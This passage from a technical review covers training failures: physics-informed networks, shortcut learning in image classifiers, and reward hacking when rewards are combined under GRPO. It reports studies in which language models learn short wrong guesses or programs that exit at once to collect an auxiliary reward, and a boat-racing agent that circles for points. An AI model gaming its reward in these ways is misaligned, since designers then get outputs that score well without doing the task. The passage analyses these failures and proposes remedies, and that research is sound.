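Krishnapriyan and colleagues kept the same network and the same kinds of term but changed the order of training. In one method, they trained on slow convection first and gradually increased the speed. At a coefficient of 30, this reduced the relative error from 90 to 2 per cent. In another, they trained the network on one short stretch of time and used its final prediction as the starting value for the next. For a reaction combined with strong diffusion, the error fell from 96 per cent to less than 2. These results show that the network had enough capacity and that the failures came from optimisation. The success of training on short stretches also fits the explanation based on fixed points, because the errors of a near-stationary answer are diluted over less time.

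*Investigating and Mitigating Failure Modes in Physics-informed Neural Networks (PINNs)* (2022) replaces the penalty with constrained optimisation and reports improvements of several orders of magnitude on benchmark problems. But constraints do not always help. The networks Rohrhofer and colleagues trained on y′ = y(1 − y²) failed even though they met the starting value exactly.

Babic, Rohrhofer and Geiger (2025), in *Stabilizing PINNs*, added a penalty aimed at unstable fixed points. For an equation u′ = f(u), its value at each point is

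exp(−(u′)²/ε) · max(f′(u), 0)

The exponential is close to 1 only where the network's output is nearly stationary, and ε sets how close to stationary it must be. The slope f′(u) is positive at an unstable fixed point and negative at a stable one. In the worked example, f′(u) = 1 − 2u, so the flat line u = 0 gets a penalty of 1 and the flat line u = 1 gets none. The true solution also gets a penalty while it is small and changing slowly, averaging about 0.2 over ten units of time if ε is 0.01. Babic and colleagues reduce the weight of this term to zero over the first half of training, so it can guide early training without distorting the final answer.

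On one equation with an unstable fixed point at zero, the success rate rose from at most 10 per cent to 100 per cent in all 25 settings. Results were more mixed for the Duffing oscillator, a model of a damped system with two resting positions. Over the longest time span, success rose from zero to between 40 and 70 per cent, depending on the starting value. The researchers say the method does not entirely eliminate convergence to wrong solutions. It also has nothing to penalise at a stable fixed point, such as the pendulum's hanging position, to which many of the failed pendulum networks had converged.

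A rival explanation is that the networks fail because of limited numerical precision. In *FP64 is All You Need*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained 2,000 networks on convection from different random starting points using 32-bit numbers, and every one failed. When they continued training failed networks with 64-bit numbers, the loss fell only slightly further, but the error dropped steeply. They conclude that the optimiser had stopped too early, on a nearly flat stretch leading to the true solution, because 32-bit numbers were not precise enough to register such small improvements. They report that, with 64-bit numbers, standard networks solved all four equations on which such networks had been known to fail.

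Xu and colleagues describe the failed networks as having a loss near zero, but this fits some of their results poorly. On the reaction equation, a standard network had a loss of about 0.2, while a more specialised design reached 0.000003, so the loss clearly distinguished the two. Their explanation is compatible with the one based on fixed points. In the worked example, the true solution has the lower loss once its residuals are small enough, and greater precision can bring a network to that point. Rohrhofer and colleagues saw something similar on a model of separating alloys, where a network stuck near a fixed point after 50,000 rounds of training had found the right solution by 200,000. But if a wrong solution has the lower loss at the accuracy a network can reach, reducing the loss further may not help.

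### Two shortcuts in one picture

The penalty on unstable fixed points removes one wrong answer but leaves others available. Image classifiers have the same problem because an image can contain several features that predict its label. *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (Li, Evtimov and colleagues, 2023) introduces a dataset, UrbanCars, to test whether reducing one shortcut strengthens another.

The task is to tell urban vehicles, such as sedans, from country vehicles, such as trucks. Each picture also has a background and an object beside the vehicle, and each of these is either urban (such as an alley or a fire hydrant) or country (such as a forest road or a cow). In the training pictures, the background and the object each match the vehicle 95 per cent of the time, independently of each other. Both therefore match in 90.25 per cent of pictures, only one matches in 9.5 per cent, and neither matches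 in 0.25 per cent. The test pictures contain all combinations equally.

Li and colleagues measure how much accuracy changes from its level on the training mix when the background, the object or both do not match the car. Two methods in the table use labels for the shortcuts. Group DRO (distributionally robust optimisation) concentrates training on the group with the highest loss, and subsampling discards pictures until all groups are the same size.

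| Method and labels used | Accuracy on training mix | Background mismatched | Object mismatched | Both mismatched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 97.6 | −15.3 | −11.2 | −69.2 |
| Group DRO, background | 96.0 | −4.2 | −26.9 | −56.5 |
| Group DRO, object | 95.7 | −31.4 | −0.5 | −54.9 |
| Group DRO, both | 91.6 | −10.9 | −3.6 | −16.4 |
| Subsampling, background | 92.6 | +1.3 | −36.4 | −35.8 |
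| Subsampling, object | 93.1 | −60.2 | +2.5 | −62.4 |
| Subsampling, both | 71.1 | −4.7 | −0.3 | −6.3 |

With labels for only one shortcut, both methods reduced the model's reliance on that shortcut and increased its reliance on the other. Two further methods showed the same pattern. This happens because, after the backgrounds are balanced, the object still matches the car 95 per cent of the time and so becomes the best remaining clue. The replacement was only partial, since all four methods, with either kind of label, did better than standard training on pictures where neither clue matched.

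Using labels for both shortcuts reduced reliance on both, but it also lowered accuracy. Subsampling by background keeps 10 per cent of the pictures, because the rarer background makes up 5 per cent of each class and the larger group has to be cut to the same size. Subsampling by both shortcuts keeps four groups of 0.25 per cent, or 1 per cent of the pictures, which probably explains most of the fall in accuracy to 71.1 per cent.

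Other methods infer the shortcut from the mistakes of a briefly trained network, so no one has to label it. The result depends on when that training stops. After one pass through the data, the network's answers matched the background in 82.6 per cent of test cases and the object in 60.6 per cent. After two passes, both figures were just over 70 per cent. When a method called EIIL used the network after one pass, it reduced the drop for mismatched backgrounds to 4.2 points but increased the drop for mismatched objects to 24.7. When it used the network after two passes, the drop was 21.5 points for backgrounds and 6.8 for objects.

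These methods mostly reweight, resample or alter the training images. The comparison also included spectral decoupling, a penalty on large scores like the one Puli and colleagues added to encourage equal margins. This penalty reduced the drop for mismatched objects from 11.2 to 3.6 points and left the drop for backgrounds almost unchanged, at 15.0 points, so it weakened one shortcut without replacing it with the other.

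### Shortcuts in ordinary photographs

Li and colleagues also looked for the effect in ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. Many of its training pictures of cartons have a Chinese watermark across the middle. Adding a similar watermark to the test pictures reduced a standard network's overall accuracy from 76.1 to 49.4 per cent, partly because the network labelled many other pictures as cartons, while its accuracy on pictures of cartons rose by 40 percentage points.

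In a second set of tests, the researchers retrained only the last layer of such a network. Training on pictures with altered textures made it less dependent on texture, but the watermark now raised its accuracy on cartons by 36 points instead of 30. They suggest that the altered pictures preserve the watermark or even make it more noticeable. This evidence is much weaker than the evidence from UrbanCars, because ImageNet has only 50 test pictures of cartons, so the six-point increase is only three pictures, and because most of the other increases on ImageNet were below 10 per cent of the original gap.

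Their own method, Last Layer Ensemble, trains several final layers on top of one shared network. One final layer learns from the original pictures, and each of the others learns from pictures altered in one way, for example with new backgrounds or with watermarks. A classifier estimates which kind of alteration a new picture most resembles and weights the final layers' answers accordingly. Separate layers help because the alterations can interfere with each other. When the researchers trained a single final layer on all of them, the carton gap on ImageNet was 18 points, compared with 10 for separate layers.

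On UrbanCars, the ensemble's accuracy was 96.7 per cent on the training mix. It fell by 2.1 points when the background was mismatched, 2.7 when the object was mismatched and 5.9 when both were. The ensemble needs no shortcut labels for individual pictures, but its designers must know the kinds of shortcut and be able to alter them. On UrbanCars they altered the same two features they had planted, so the result shows what the method can do when its designers know every shortcut.

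Later comparisons also found that it is hard to remove several shortcuts at once. *BAdd* (2024) reports that most methods it tested on UrbanCars struggled with both features. In *BiasEdit* (2026), the task was to recognise smiles in celebrity photographs when both gender and age predicted the answer. Standard training got 46.9 per cent right in the worst group. Five earlier methods for removing shortcuts got between 34.8 and 53.8 per cent, and guessing would give 50.

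### Penalties that cannot tell causes from shortcuts

The methods in the UrbanCars tests used labels that identified which shortcuts to reduce, but general-purpose penalties on a model's weights don't use such labels. In *Do Regularization Methods for Shortcut Mitigation Work As Intended?*, Hong, Papanikolaou and Parbhoo (2025) examine when these penalties work. They assume that a prediction has some known causes, which experts have listed, and some unknown ones. A pre-trained network extracts the unknown causes from the data, along with shortcuts. Designers then penalise the weights on everything except the known causes, hoping that the weights on the shortcuts will shrink to zero.

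Two common penalties are L1, the sum of the weights' absolute values, and L2, the sum of their squares. Suppose the outcome depends on two unknown causes, U₁ and U₂, each with a true weight of 1. In the training data, a shortcut S happens to equal 0.7U₁ + 0.7U₂. The following models then make identical predictions in training:

| Weights on U₁ and U₂ | Weight on S | L1 penalty | L2 penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
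| 1 and 1 | 0 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.71 | 1.71 | 1.01 |
| 0 and 0 | 1.43 | 1.43 | 2.04 |

L1 favours the model that uses only the shortcut, because one weight incurs a smaller penalty than two, while L2 favours the mixture. Neither favours the correct model. If S were instead a combination of known causes, the model could use those causes without penalty, and either L1 or L2 would remove the shortcut.

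Hong and colleagues found this pattern in artificial data with two known causes, two unknown causes and a shortcut whose correlations disappeared at test time. All the penalties worked when the shortcut was related only to the known causes. When it was related to the unknown causes, L1 put all the weight on the shortcut, and L2 spread the weight between the shortcut and the causes. Both made the model depend more on the shortcut than it did without a penalty. This result contradicts the paper's proof that L2 cannot increase the weight on a shortcut. L2 limits the sum of the squared weights, and one weight can grow while that sum shrinks.

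One penalty, causal effect regularisation, succeeded in all the artificial tests with linear models. It multiplies each squared weight by the inverse of the feature's estimated effect on the outcome. The researchers set the shortcut's effect to 0.001 and every other effect to 1, so the penalty for a weight on the shortcut was 1,000 times as large as for an equal weight on any other feature. They had therefore built knowledge of which feature was the shortcut into the penalty. The penalty of Makar and colleagues likewise relied on labels for the background. In practice, designers would have to estimate the effects, and Hong and colleagues warn that poor estimates can make a model rely on shortcuts.

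The penalties can also suppress useful features. When the task was to decide whether one sentence contradicts another, negative words such as "not" served as the shortcut, and a penalty strong enough to reduce reliance on them made the predictions worse because it suppressed useful features as well. The same penalties worked well on handwritten digits whose colour matched the label in training and was reversed in testing. Raising their strength from 0.001 to 0.1 improved the AUROC by nearly 0.9. In hospital data, where the outcome was the length of a patient's stay in intensive care, the researchers created ten shortcuts from the outcome itself and found them difficult to remove.

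With a neural network instead of the linear model, the penalties failed even when the shortcut was related only to known causes. Hong and colleagues suggest that deeper layers weaken a penalty's effect on the first layer. They recommend simpler models where possible, but that advice is hard to apply to large image or language models.

### Groups as competing objectives

Designers can change how much each kind of example counts instead of penalising features. *Improving Robustness to Multiple Spurious Correlations by Multi-Objective Optimization* (Kim, Kang and colleagues, 2024) divides the training data into groups that encourage different shortcuts, then minimises a weighted sum of the groups' losses.

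In UrbanCars, the pictures could be divided into four groups: those where both the background and the object match the car, only the background matches, only the object matches, or neither matches. A model that relies on the background does well on the first two groups and badly on the other two. The same sum therefore includes its gains on some groups and its losses on others, and switching to the object would only change which groups have the losses.

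The weights change during training to reduce conflicts between the groups and reach a minimax Pareto solution. A model is Pareto efficient if no other model does better on one group without doing worse on another, and the minimax solution is the efficient model whose worst-off group does best. For fixed positive weights, any model that minimises the weighted sum of group losses is Pareto efficient, since a model that improved one group and harmed none would have a lower sum. A penalty on the gap between groups does not guarantee efficiency. *Fairness-informed Pareto Optimization* (2026) found that, on three samples of employment data, fairness penalties led to models well away from the Pareto front, the set of efficient models.

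Kim and colleagues report that their method performed best among those they compared on three datasets with several shortcuts, including MultiCelebA, a benchmark they built. It also did well on standard datasets with one shortcut. The results on several shortcuts agree with those on UrbanCars, where methods that had labels for both shortcuts reduced both.

Like the example weights of Makar and colleagues, this approach can require very large weights for small groups. If the four UrbanCars groups count equally, each picture in which neither clue matches the label counts 361 times as much as a picture in which both do. Someone must also know or infer the shortcuts to form the groups. A shortcut that predicts the label equally well in every group lowers every group's loss, so no choice of weights will discourage it.

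## Does the way rewards are combined cause the failure?

Adding rewards together can give a long correct answer and a short wrong one the same total, a tie that Yuan and colleagues call profile aliasing. In *Multi-Reward Hacking*, an October 2026 preprint, Li and colleagues argue that the problem goes beyond ties. They claim that training can drive a model towards short wrong answers even when both rewards measure something worthwhile and the model starts out mostly attempting correct answers. They attribute this to the aggregation rule rather than the individual rewards.

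### A model with two rewards

Li and colleagues analyse a policy that responds to a single prompt with one of three actions. The primary reward (say, correctness) and the auxiliary reward (say, brevity) are each either 0 or 1. The auxiliary action always earns the auxiliary reward, the primary action is an attempt at the primary reward, and the null action earns nothing. The primary and auxiliary actions have the same chance of earning both rewards, called the compatibility, η. The primary success rate, ρ, is the chance that the primary action earns the primary reward when it does not earn both.

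| Outcome | Auxiliary action | Primary action | Auxiliary, η = 0.1 and ρ = 0.9 | Primary, η = 0.1 and ρ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both rewards | η | η | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Primary reward only | 0 | (1 − η)ρ | 0 | 0.81 |
| Auxiliary reward only | 1 − η | 0 | 0.90 | 0 |
| Neither | 0 | (1 − η)(1 − ρ) | 0 | 0.09 |

If training uses the average of the two rewards, the auxiliary action scores 0.10 × 1 + 0.90 × 0.5 = 0.55. The primary action scores 0.10 × 1 + 0.81 × 0.5 = 0.505, which is 0.045 lower, because a short guess always earns the brevity reward, while an attempt at a correct answer sometimes fails. If the designers' true reward instead gives correctness a weight of 0.9 and brevity 0.1, the auxiliary action is worth only 0.9 × 0.10 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.19, and the primary action is worth 0.9 × 0.91 + 0.1 × 0.10, or about 0.83.

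Li and colleagues prove that if η and ρ are both below 1, the probability of the auxiliary action keeps rising under GRPO and approaches 1, whatever the starting probabilities. The theorem covers every symmetric aggregation rule (one whose result stays the same when the two rewards swap values) that scores earning one reward above earning none, and earning both at least as high as earning one.

The proof compares the two actions on each random draw. With probability η, each action earns both rewards, so they score the same. Otherwise the auxiliary action always earns one reward, while the primary action earns one with probability ρ or nothing. The auxiliary action therefore never scores lower, and it scores higher with probability (1 − η)(1 − ρ). Raising one response's reward while the rest of its group stays the same never lowers its GRPO advantage, so the auxiliary action has the higher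 average advantage at every stage of training.

A common primary action can still pull ahead of a rare auxiliary one for a while, because an update also depends on how often the policy chooses an action. But the advantages in a group always sum to zero, so once the policy has almost stopped choosing the null action, the auxiliary action's average advantage must be positive and the primary action's negative. The auxiliary action then gains on the primary action and overtakes it. In one calculation, the policy began with probabilities of 0.45 for the primary action and 0.05 for the auxiliary one. GRPO at first favoured the primary action, but after 10,235 updates the auxiliary action had a probability of 0.99.

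The theorem describes long-run behavior, which can take many updates to reach. One calculation, with η at 0.8 and ρ at 0.5, needed a million. The proof also uses average updates instead of sampled groups, and its three actions share no parameters, unlike the responses of a language model.

If ρ is exactly 1, the two actions tie, and the objective doesn't determine which one wins, as with the 200 applicants. Whichever action is more likely at the start wins. When the researchers simulated sampled groups with both actions equally likely at the start, each action won about half the time.

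Whether favoring the auxiliary action counts as hacking depends on the true reward. If designers care only about the primary reward, it is hacking whenever ρ is above zero. If they care about both, with weights w_P and w_A, it is hacking when ρ·w_P is greater than w_A. Someone who thinks better objectives would solve the problem can therefore object that the example shows only that the weights were wrong. Designers who value correctness nine times as much as brevity should not have weighted them equally, and the correct weights would favor the primary action.

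### Why a small weight may not help

Under GRPO, however, the weights can disappear. Suppose a model writes eight responses to a hard problem, one of which is short and wrong while the other seven are long and wrong. If brevity has a weight of w, the rewards are w and seven zeros. Their mean is w/8 and their standard deviation is √7·w/8, so the short response's advantage is

(w − w/8) / (√7·w/8) = √7 ≈ 2.65

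The weight w cancels, so the short wrong answer gets the same advantage as the only correct answer in a group of eight, whether w is 0.5 or 0.001.

A single correct response can change this. With weights of 0.9 and 0.1, suppose one response is correct but long, one is short but wrong, and six receive no reward. The mean reward is 0.125, so the short wrong response falls slightly below average and gets an advantage of about −0.08, while the correct one gets about 2.63. The small weight works as intended here, but it fails on problems so hard for the model that often no response in the group is correct.

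Li and colleagues calculated how large the auxiliary weight could be, relative to the primary weight, before GRPO switched to the auxiliary action. They assumed that no response could earn both rewards.

| Primary success rate ρ | Largest safe ratio, starting mostly with the primary action | Largest safe ratio, starting mostly with the auxiliary action | Ratio at which the actions' expected rewards are equal |
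|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1 | 1 | 0.9 |
| 0.7 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.7 |
| 0.5 | 0.52 | 0.29 | 0.5 |
| 0.3 | 0.21 | 0 | 0.3 |

When the primary task is easy, any auxiliary weight below the primary one is safe. At ρ = 0.3, the safe range depends on where training starts, and from the worse start even an auxiliary-to-primary weight ratio of 0.001 was too large. At the same ρ and a ratio of 0.25, the weighted sum is higher for the primary action (0.30) than for the auxiliary action (0.25), yet GRPO still moves to the auxiliary action. This partly answers the objection about wrong weights, because training can fail even when the weighted objective favors the right action.

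One remedy is to drop the problems on which the weight cancels. In *LightningRL*, Hu, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained language models that can write several tokens at once, with one reward for correctness and another for speed. The speed reward dominates when every response in a group is wrong, so they kept a problem only if at least one sampled response was correct and the responses differed enough in speed. Without this filter, training on a set of school mathematics problems eventually collapsed. The drawback is that problems the model never solves contribute nothing to its training.

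Another response is to stop dividing by the standard deviation, as a variant called Dr. GRPO does. Without that division, the last column of the table gives the safe ratio for the two-reward model from any starting point. Li and colleagues tried Dr. GRPO on language models only with equal weights, where their theorem predicts failure, and it failed. They did not test whether it makes small weights reliable.

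### Experiments on mathematics and programs

In the main experiments, Li and colleagues trained two models from Alibaba's Qwen3 family, with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, on hard mathematics problems. Training lasted 500 steps, with a limit of 512 tokens per response. The primary reward was always for a correct final answer. In one setting, the auxiliary reward was for responses under 200 tokens. In the other, it was for a negative final answer, which is correct for only about 5 per cent of the problems. The figures below are pass@4, the share of 1,498 held-out problems for which at least one of four responses is correct.

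| Training reward | 1.7B, brevity | 1.7B, negative answers | 4B, brevity | 4B, negative answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 0.140 | 0.140 | 0.076 | 0.076 |
| Correctness alone | 0.481 | 0.481 | 0.634 | 0.634 |
| Equal sum | 0.138 | 0.026 | 0.220 | 0.041 |
| Weights of 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.202 | 0.040 | 0.213 | 0.616 |
| Smaller of the two rewards | 0.142 | 0.387 | 0.219 | 0.051 |
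| Each reward normalised separately (MO-GRPO) | 0.151 | 0.033 | 0.217 | 0.021 |
| Auxiliary reward for correct answers only (TAG) | 0.453 | 0.494 | 0.581 | 0.632 |

With the equal sum, both models learned to skip the reasoning and guess in about nine tokens. When asked for the remainder when 46⁹²⁵ is divided by 21, the smaller model replied only that the answer was 1. The model trained on correctness alone took 205 tokens to reach the right answer, 4. In the other setting, the models gave negative answers almost every time.

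Only the brevity setting tests the claim about sound rewards, because nobody would want a reward for negative answers. Even there, a sceptic could say that the designers wanted short *correct* answers, so a reward for any short answer was a bad term. After training on the equal sum, 20.7 per cent of the larger model's responses were both correct and short, compared with 11.8 per cent after training on correctness alone, but only because some of its guesses were right.

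Smaller weights mostly delayed the collapse. On the 1.7B model, the researchers tried auxiliary weights from 0.1 to 0.5 in the negative-answer setting. Every run ended with nearly all answers negative and only 2 to 3 per cent of responses correct, compared with 31 per cent when correctness was the only reward. The larger model avoided the collapse with weights of 0.9 and 0.1. It scored 0.616, almost as high as with correctness alone, and gave negative answers only 4 per cent of the time. The same weights failed on that model when the auxiliary reward was for brevity. The larger model's success in the negative-answer setting fits the analysis if it solves more problems and so faces fewer groups with no correct response. But a weight that works for one model and reward may fail for another.

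The theorem does not explain every failure. It does not apply to using the smaller of the two rewards, because that rule gives no credit for a short wrong answer, yet the rule still failed in the brevity setting. In the two-reward model, both actions would earn this reward with probability η, so they would tie. Under this rule, a model earns nothing for working a problem out at length, even if its answer is correct, and it can collect the reward by guessing briefly and sometimes being right.

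A common safeguard in RL is a penalty for moving away from the starting model, measured by KL divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical. A weak penalty did not prevent the collapse, and one 100 times as strong left the models barely better than before training.

Li and colleagues found the same pattern in programming, where the primary reward was for passing all the tests. When programs also earned a reward for running in under 60 milliseconds, adding the two rewards with equal weight reduced the larger model's pass@4 from 0.593 to 0.350. When the time limit was 3 milliseconds, which no correct program they measured could meet, the model learned to write programs that stopped at once, and its pass@4 fell to 0.108. The smaller model solved no problems in that setting.

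A Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters took longer to fail. With a reward for negative answers, its accuracy kept pace with correctness-only training for most of the run, then fell to 4.4 per cent. A shorter experiment would have made summing the rewards look safe at this scale. In the brevity setting, accuracy fell early, recovered and then fluctuated, ending at 57.9 per cent, compared with 70.8 per cent for correctness alone.

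### Auxiliary credit only for correct answers

The remedy that Li and colleagues propose is Trust-Anchored Gating (TAG). It treats one reward as the anchor and pays the others only when a response earns the anchor. With correctness as the anchor and one auxiliary reward, the training reward is

R = r_P · (1 + λr_A) / (1 + λ)

where λ sets the size of the auxiliary bonus. At λ = 1, a wrong answer scores 0 whether it is short or long, a long correct answer scores 0.5 and a short correct answer scores 1. In the first example, the auxiliary action now averages 0.10 and the primary action 0.505. The hard problem that gave the short wrong answer an advantage of 2.65 no longer affects training, because all eight responses score zero.

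Li and colleagues prove that, under this reward, GRPO moves towards the primary action from any starting point if ρ is above 0, η is below 1 and λ is positive. In the experiments, results were less sensitive to λ than to the weights in a sum. On the 1.7B model with the brevity reward, accuracy stayed between 25.4 and 28.2 per cent as λ went from 0.25 to 4.

On the 4B model, TAG reduced the average length from 310 tokens to 175 and pass@4 from 0.634 to 0.581. The share of responses that were both correct and short rose to 33.2 per cent, the highest of any method. In programming, TAG matched the scores of correctness-only training and produced somewhat faster programs. When correctness, brevity and negative answers were all rewarded, the 4B model answered correctly 1.8 per cent of the time after training on the sum of the rewards, 45.2 per cent with TAG, and 50.3 per cent after training on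 correctness alone.

Even with TAG, 55 per cent of the 1.7B model's responses were short and most of those were wrong, whereas only 11 per cent were short after training on correctness alone. TAG does not reward short wrong answers, but it gives brief correct answers a higher reward, and a model that learns to be brief for this reason will also be brief on problems it gets wrong. TAG reduced accuracy more on Meta's Llama models, from 76.6 per cent after training on correctness alone to 65.7 per cent for the 3-billion-parameter model and 62.7 per cent for the 8-billion one. Several simpler rules kept accuracy between 55 and 62 per cent on these models, because the models learned to reason within the length limit instead of guessing.

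### Choosing which reward to trust

Designers usually know that correctness matters more than brevity. When they do not know which reward should be the anchor, Li and colleagues suggest training a separate copy of the model on each reward for 300 steps and choosing the reward that changes the model least. They reason that an exploit is usually something the starting model would almost never have written, such as the same negative number in reply to every question, so training on an exploitable reward changes the model a lot.

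They measure the distance between the newly trained copy and the starting model with the reverse KL divergence. To calculate it, they take responses from the copy and average the logarithm of the ratio between the copy's probability of writing each response and the starting model's. They divide this by the number of tokens so that copies that write at different lengths can be compared. The forward KL divergence instead uses responses from the starting model, which almost never contain the exploit.

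For example, suppose that 5 per cent of the new copy's responses are of a kind that the starting model gave once in a million responses, and that the new copy otherwise behaves as before. The forward divergence is at most −ln(0.95), or about 0.05, however rare such responses were in the starting model. The reverse divergence is at least 0.05 × ln(0.05/0.000001) − 0.05, or about 0.49, and would be higher if they had been rarer.

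By the reverse measure, the copy trained on correctness moved least in every mathematics and programming setting with the two smaller Qwen3 models. In mathematics, the copy trained on the auxiliary reward moved 2.8 to 23 times as far. Using the forward measure would have led to the wrong anchor for the 4B model with the brevity reward, because the correctness copy scored 0.68 and the brevity copy only 0.15.

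But a reward that changes the model only slightly is not necessarily trustworthy. In the two-reward model, the reverse divergence after full training on one reward is −ln p, where p is the starting probability of the action that the reward favours. If the model starts with a probability of 0.6 for the auxiliary action and 0.1 for the primary one, the divergences are 0.51 and 2.30, and the procedure picks the auxiliary reward. The procedure therefore works when the starting model rarely takes the shortcut, but could fail when the model already tends to take it. Li and colleagues acknowledge that low drift does not guarantee agreement with the true reward. They also leave open what to do when several rewards are primary, or when none deserves priority.

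### Normalising each reward separately

Two earlier methods change how GRPO converts rewards into advantages. *MO-GRPO* (Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues, 2025) is based on the observation that the reward with the largest variance dominates a sum. If two uncorrelated rewards have standard deviations of 1 and 5, their sum has a standard deviation of √26, or about 5.1. The advantage has a correlation of about 0.20 with the first reward and 0.98 with the second, so training nearly ignores the first.

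MO-GRPO normalises each reward within the group before adding them:

Aᵢ = Σₖ (rᵢₖ − mean of reward k) / (standard deviation of reward k)

Both correlations become 1/√2, or about 0.71, and rescaling a reward no longer has any effect, so designers can combine rewards measured in different units without tuning them first.

Ichihara and colleagues tested this on translation from English into Japanese, with one reward for accuracy and another for readability. With ordinary GRPO, a Llama model raised its readability score from 0.67 to 0.90 by avoiding difficult Japanese words, and eventually wrote simple English instead of Japanese. Its accuracy score fell from 0.65 to 0.60, and a judge model not used in training rated its translations better than the untrained model's only 35.6 per cent of the time. With MO-GRPO, readability rose only to 0.69, but accuracy rose to 0.66 and the judge rated the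 translations better than the untrained model's 68.8 per cent of the time.

This success and the failures Li and colleagues report involve different problems. In the translation task, one reward outweighed the other because of its scale, which MO-GRPO corrects. In the mathematics task, one reward was much easier to earn. If all eight responses are wrong and only one is short, correctness does not vary and so contributes nothing, but normalised brevity still gives the short response an advantage of 2.65. The theorem about symmetric rules does not cover MO-GRPO, and in the two-reward model MO-GRPO sometimes kept the primary action where GRPO abandoned it. At ρ = 0.9, this happened only when η was above 0.18 and the start was favourable.

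Liu, Dong and colleagues (January 2026) reached the same formula in *GDPO* by asking what information GRPO discards. Suppose a model writes two responses, each of which can earn two rewards of 1 point. GRPO gives the same advantages, −0.71 and 0.71, whether the totals are 0 and 1, 0 and 2, or 1 and 2. (These figures use the sample standard deviation; the formula given earlier would make them −1 and 1.) GDPO normalises each reward separately before adding them together, so the advantages for totals of 0 and 2 become −1.41 and 1.41, and a response that earns both rewards gets a larger advantage than one that earns only one. GDPO then rescales the advantages across the whole batch of prompts.

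With equal weights, GDPO cannot separate three responses that each total 1 when two earned only the first reward and the third earned only the second, although Liu and colleagues say it can. Each response's second reward is 1 minus its first, so its two normalised rewards are equal and opposite and cancel. GDPO therefore does not break the most important tie, which is between a response that is only correct and one that is only short.

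GDPO outperformed GRPO in most of the reported tests. In a task where a 1.5-billion-parameter model had to call software tools, average accuracy over five runs rose from 30.2 to 32.8 per cent, and correct formatting from 76.3 to 80.7 per cent. Removing GRPO's division by the standard deviation, as Dr. GRPO does, is a simpler remedy, but it gave 29.3 per cent accuracy and no correctly formatted answers.

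In mathematics, the auxiliary reward went to responses of up to 4,000 tokens. With both methods, a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model learned to meet this limit within about 100 steps, and its correctness fell at first. Correctness then recovered and kept improving with GDPO, but with GRPO it began to fall again after about 400 steps.

Because GDPO applies weights after normalising, a weight of 0.1 really does cut the lone short answer's advantage to a tenth before the final rescaling. Still, when Liu and colleagues lowered the length reward's weight from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 on a larger DeepSeek model, the share of overlong responses barely changed. They had more success with a reward for length that only correct answers could earn. These are the results for that model on AIME, a set of competition problems:

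| Training | Correct | Over 4,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 55.4% | 85.6% |
| GRPO, length reward for any answer | 50.2% | 2.1% |
| GDPO, length reward for any answer | 53.1% | 0.2% |
| GRPO, length reward for correct answers only | 53.3% | 29.2% |
| GDPO, length reward for correct answers only | 57.7% | 12.3% |

Adding this conditional reward to the correctness reward gives totals of 0 for any wrong answer, 1 for a long correct one and 2 for a short correct one. GRPO ignores the overall scale, so this is the same training signal as TAG with λ = 1. Liu and colleagues credit the idea to earlier work. Li and colleagues add the theorem, the procedure for choosing an anchor and a broad comparison, though they tested MO-GRPO and not GDPO. The AIME results matter because a limit of 4,000 tokens is a more ordinary engineering goal than the artificial rewards in *Multi-Reward Hacking*.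 The failure was also much milder, as rewarding short answers whether or not they were correct lowered the model's accuracy by 2 to 5 points but did not reduce it to guessing.

Designers can also avoid adding the rewards together. In *Alternating Reinforcement Learning with Contextual Rubric Rewards*, Lan, Xiong and colleagues (2026) trained models to answer health questions, with a judge model grading the answers on five qualities such as accuracy and completeness. They optimised one quality at a time, switching qualities between stages. A 4-billion-parameter model scored 0.716 this way and 0.690 with the weighted sum. The reason for the improvement is uncertain. They argue that averaging weakens training because it makes the rewards within a group more alike, but GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, so a smaller spread does not by itself produce smaller advantages.

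### Limits on each reward

Constrained training lets the weight on each reward change as the model learns. Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023), in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, studied sums of reward models, which are networks trained to predict human judgements. Raising a reward model's score improves the text only up to a threshold. They found that this threshold depends heavily on how the reward models in the sum are correlated, so testing each one alone may give the wrong limits.

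*Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) explains that designers can find the threshold by training a model to maximise the reward without restraint and plotting its scores against a better measure of quality. They then train a new model to reach the threshold while staying close to the starting model. Lagrange multipliers serve as the weights and keep each reward near its threshold. Moskovitz and colleagues report that this method improved the quality of the results, and describe a way to find the thresholds within a single run.

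Li and colleagues included a constrained method in their comparison, but it did not fully test this idea. Their version required at least half the responses to earn the auxiliary reward. When more than half did, it lowered that reward's weight but never penalised the model for the excess. On the Llama models with the brevity reward, the method kept accuracy above 60 per cent, close to TAG's results. On the 4B Qwen3 model, responses shrank to nine tokens and pass@4 ended at 0.222.

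The Qwen3 result suggests that repairing the objective during training may not reverse the failure. Once most responses were short, the weight on brevity fell to zero within about 20 steps. From then on, the model trained on correctness alone, the same reward with which another copy reached 0.634, but it never returned to longer answers. It had probably stopped writing worked solutions altogether, so there were none to reward.

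## Do more detailed rewards leave less to exploit?

A better way of combining rewards cannot make up for something that none of them measures. Designers can measure more by rewarding intermediate steps, adding terms for safety or comfort, or having a judge model grade each response against a list of criteria. They hope that a more detailed reward will describe the task more completely and so leave fewer ways to score well without doing it. But a model may also learn to satisfy each new measurement without doing what it was meant to reward.

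### Points along a race course

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent that learned to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. Most people would take the aim to be finishing the race quickly, and OpenAI had assumed that the score would reflect this. But the game gives points for hitting targets along the route and none directly for progress. The agent circled in a lagoon, knocking over the same three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way, yet it scored on average 20 per cent more than human players.

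Krakovna and colleagues at DeepMind classify the reward for hitting targets as a shaping reward that changed the best policy, as did the bicycle agent's reward for riding towards the goal. A single reward for finishing would not have had this loophole, but an untrained agent might rarely have earned that reward. OpenAI thought a very small amount of human feedback on the agent's play might have prevented the circling.

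### Driving rewards that prefer a crash

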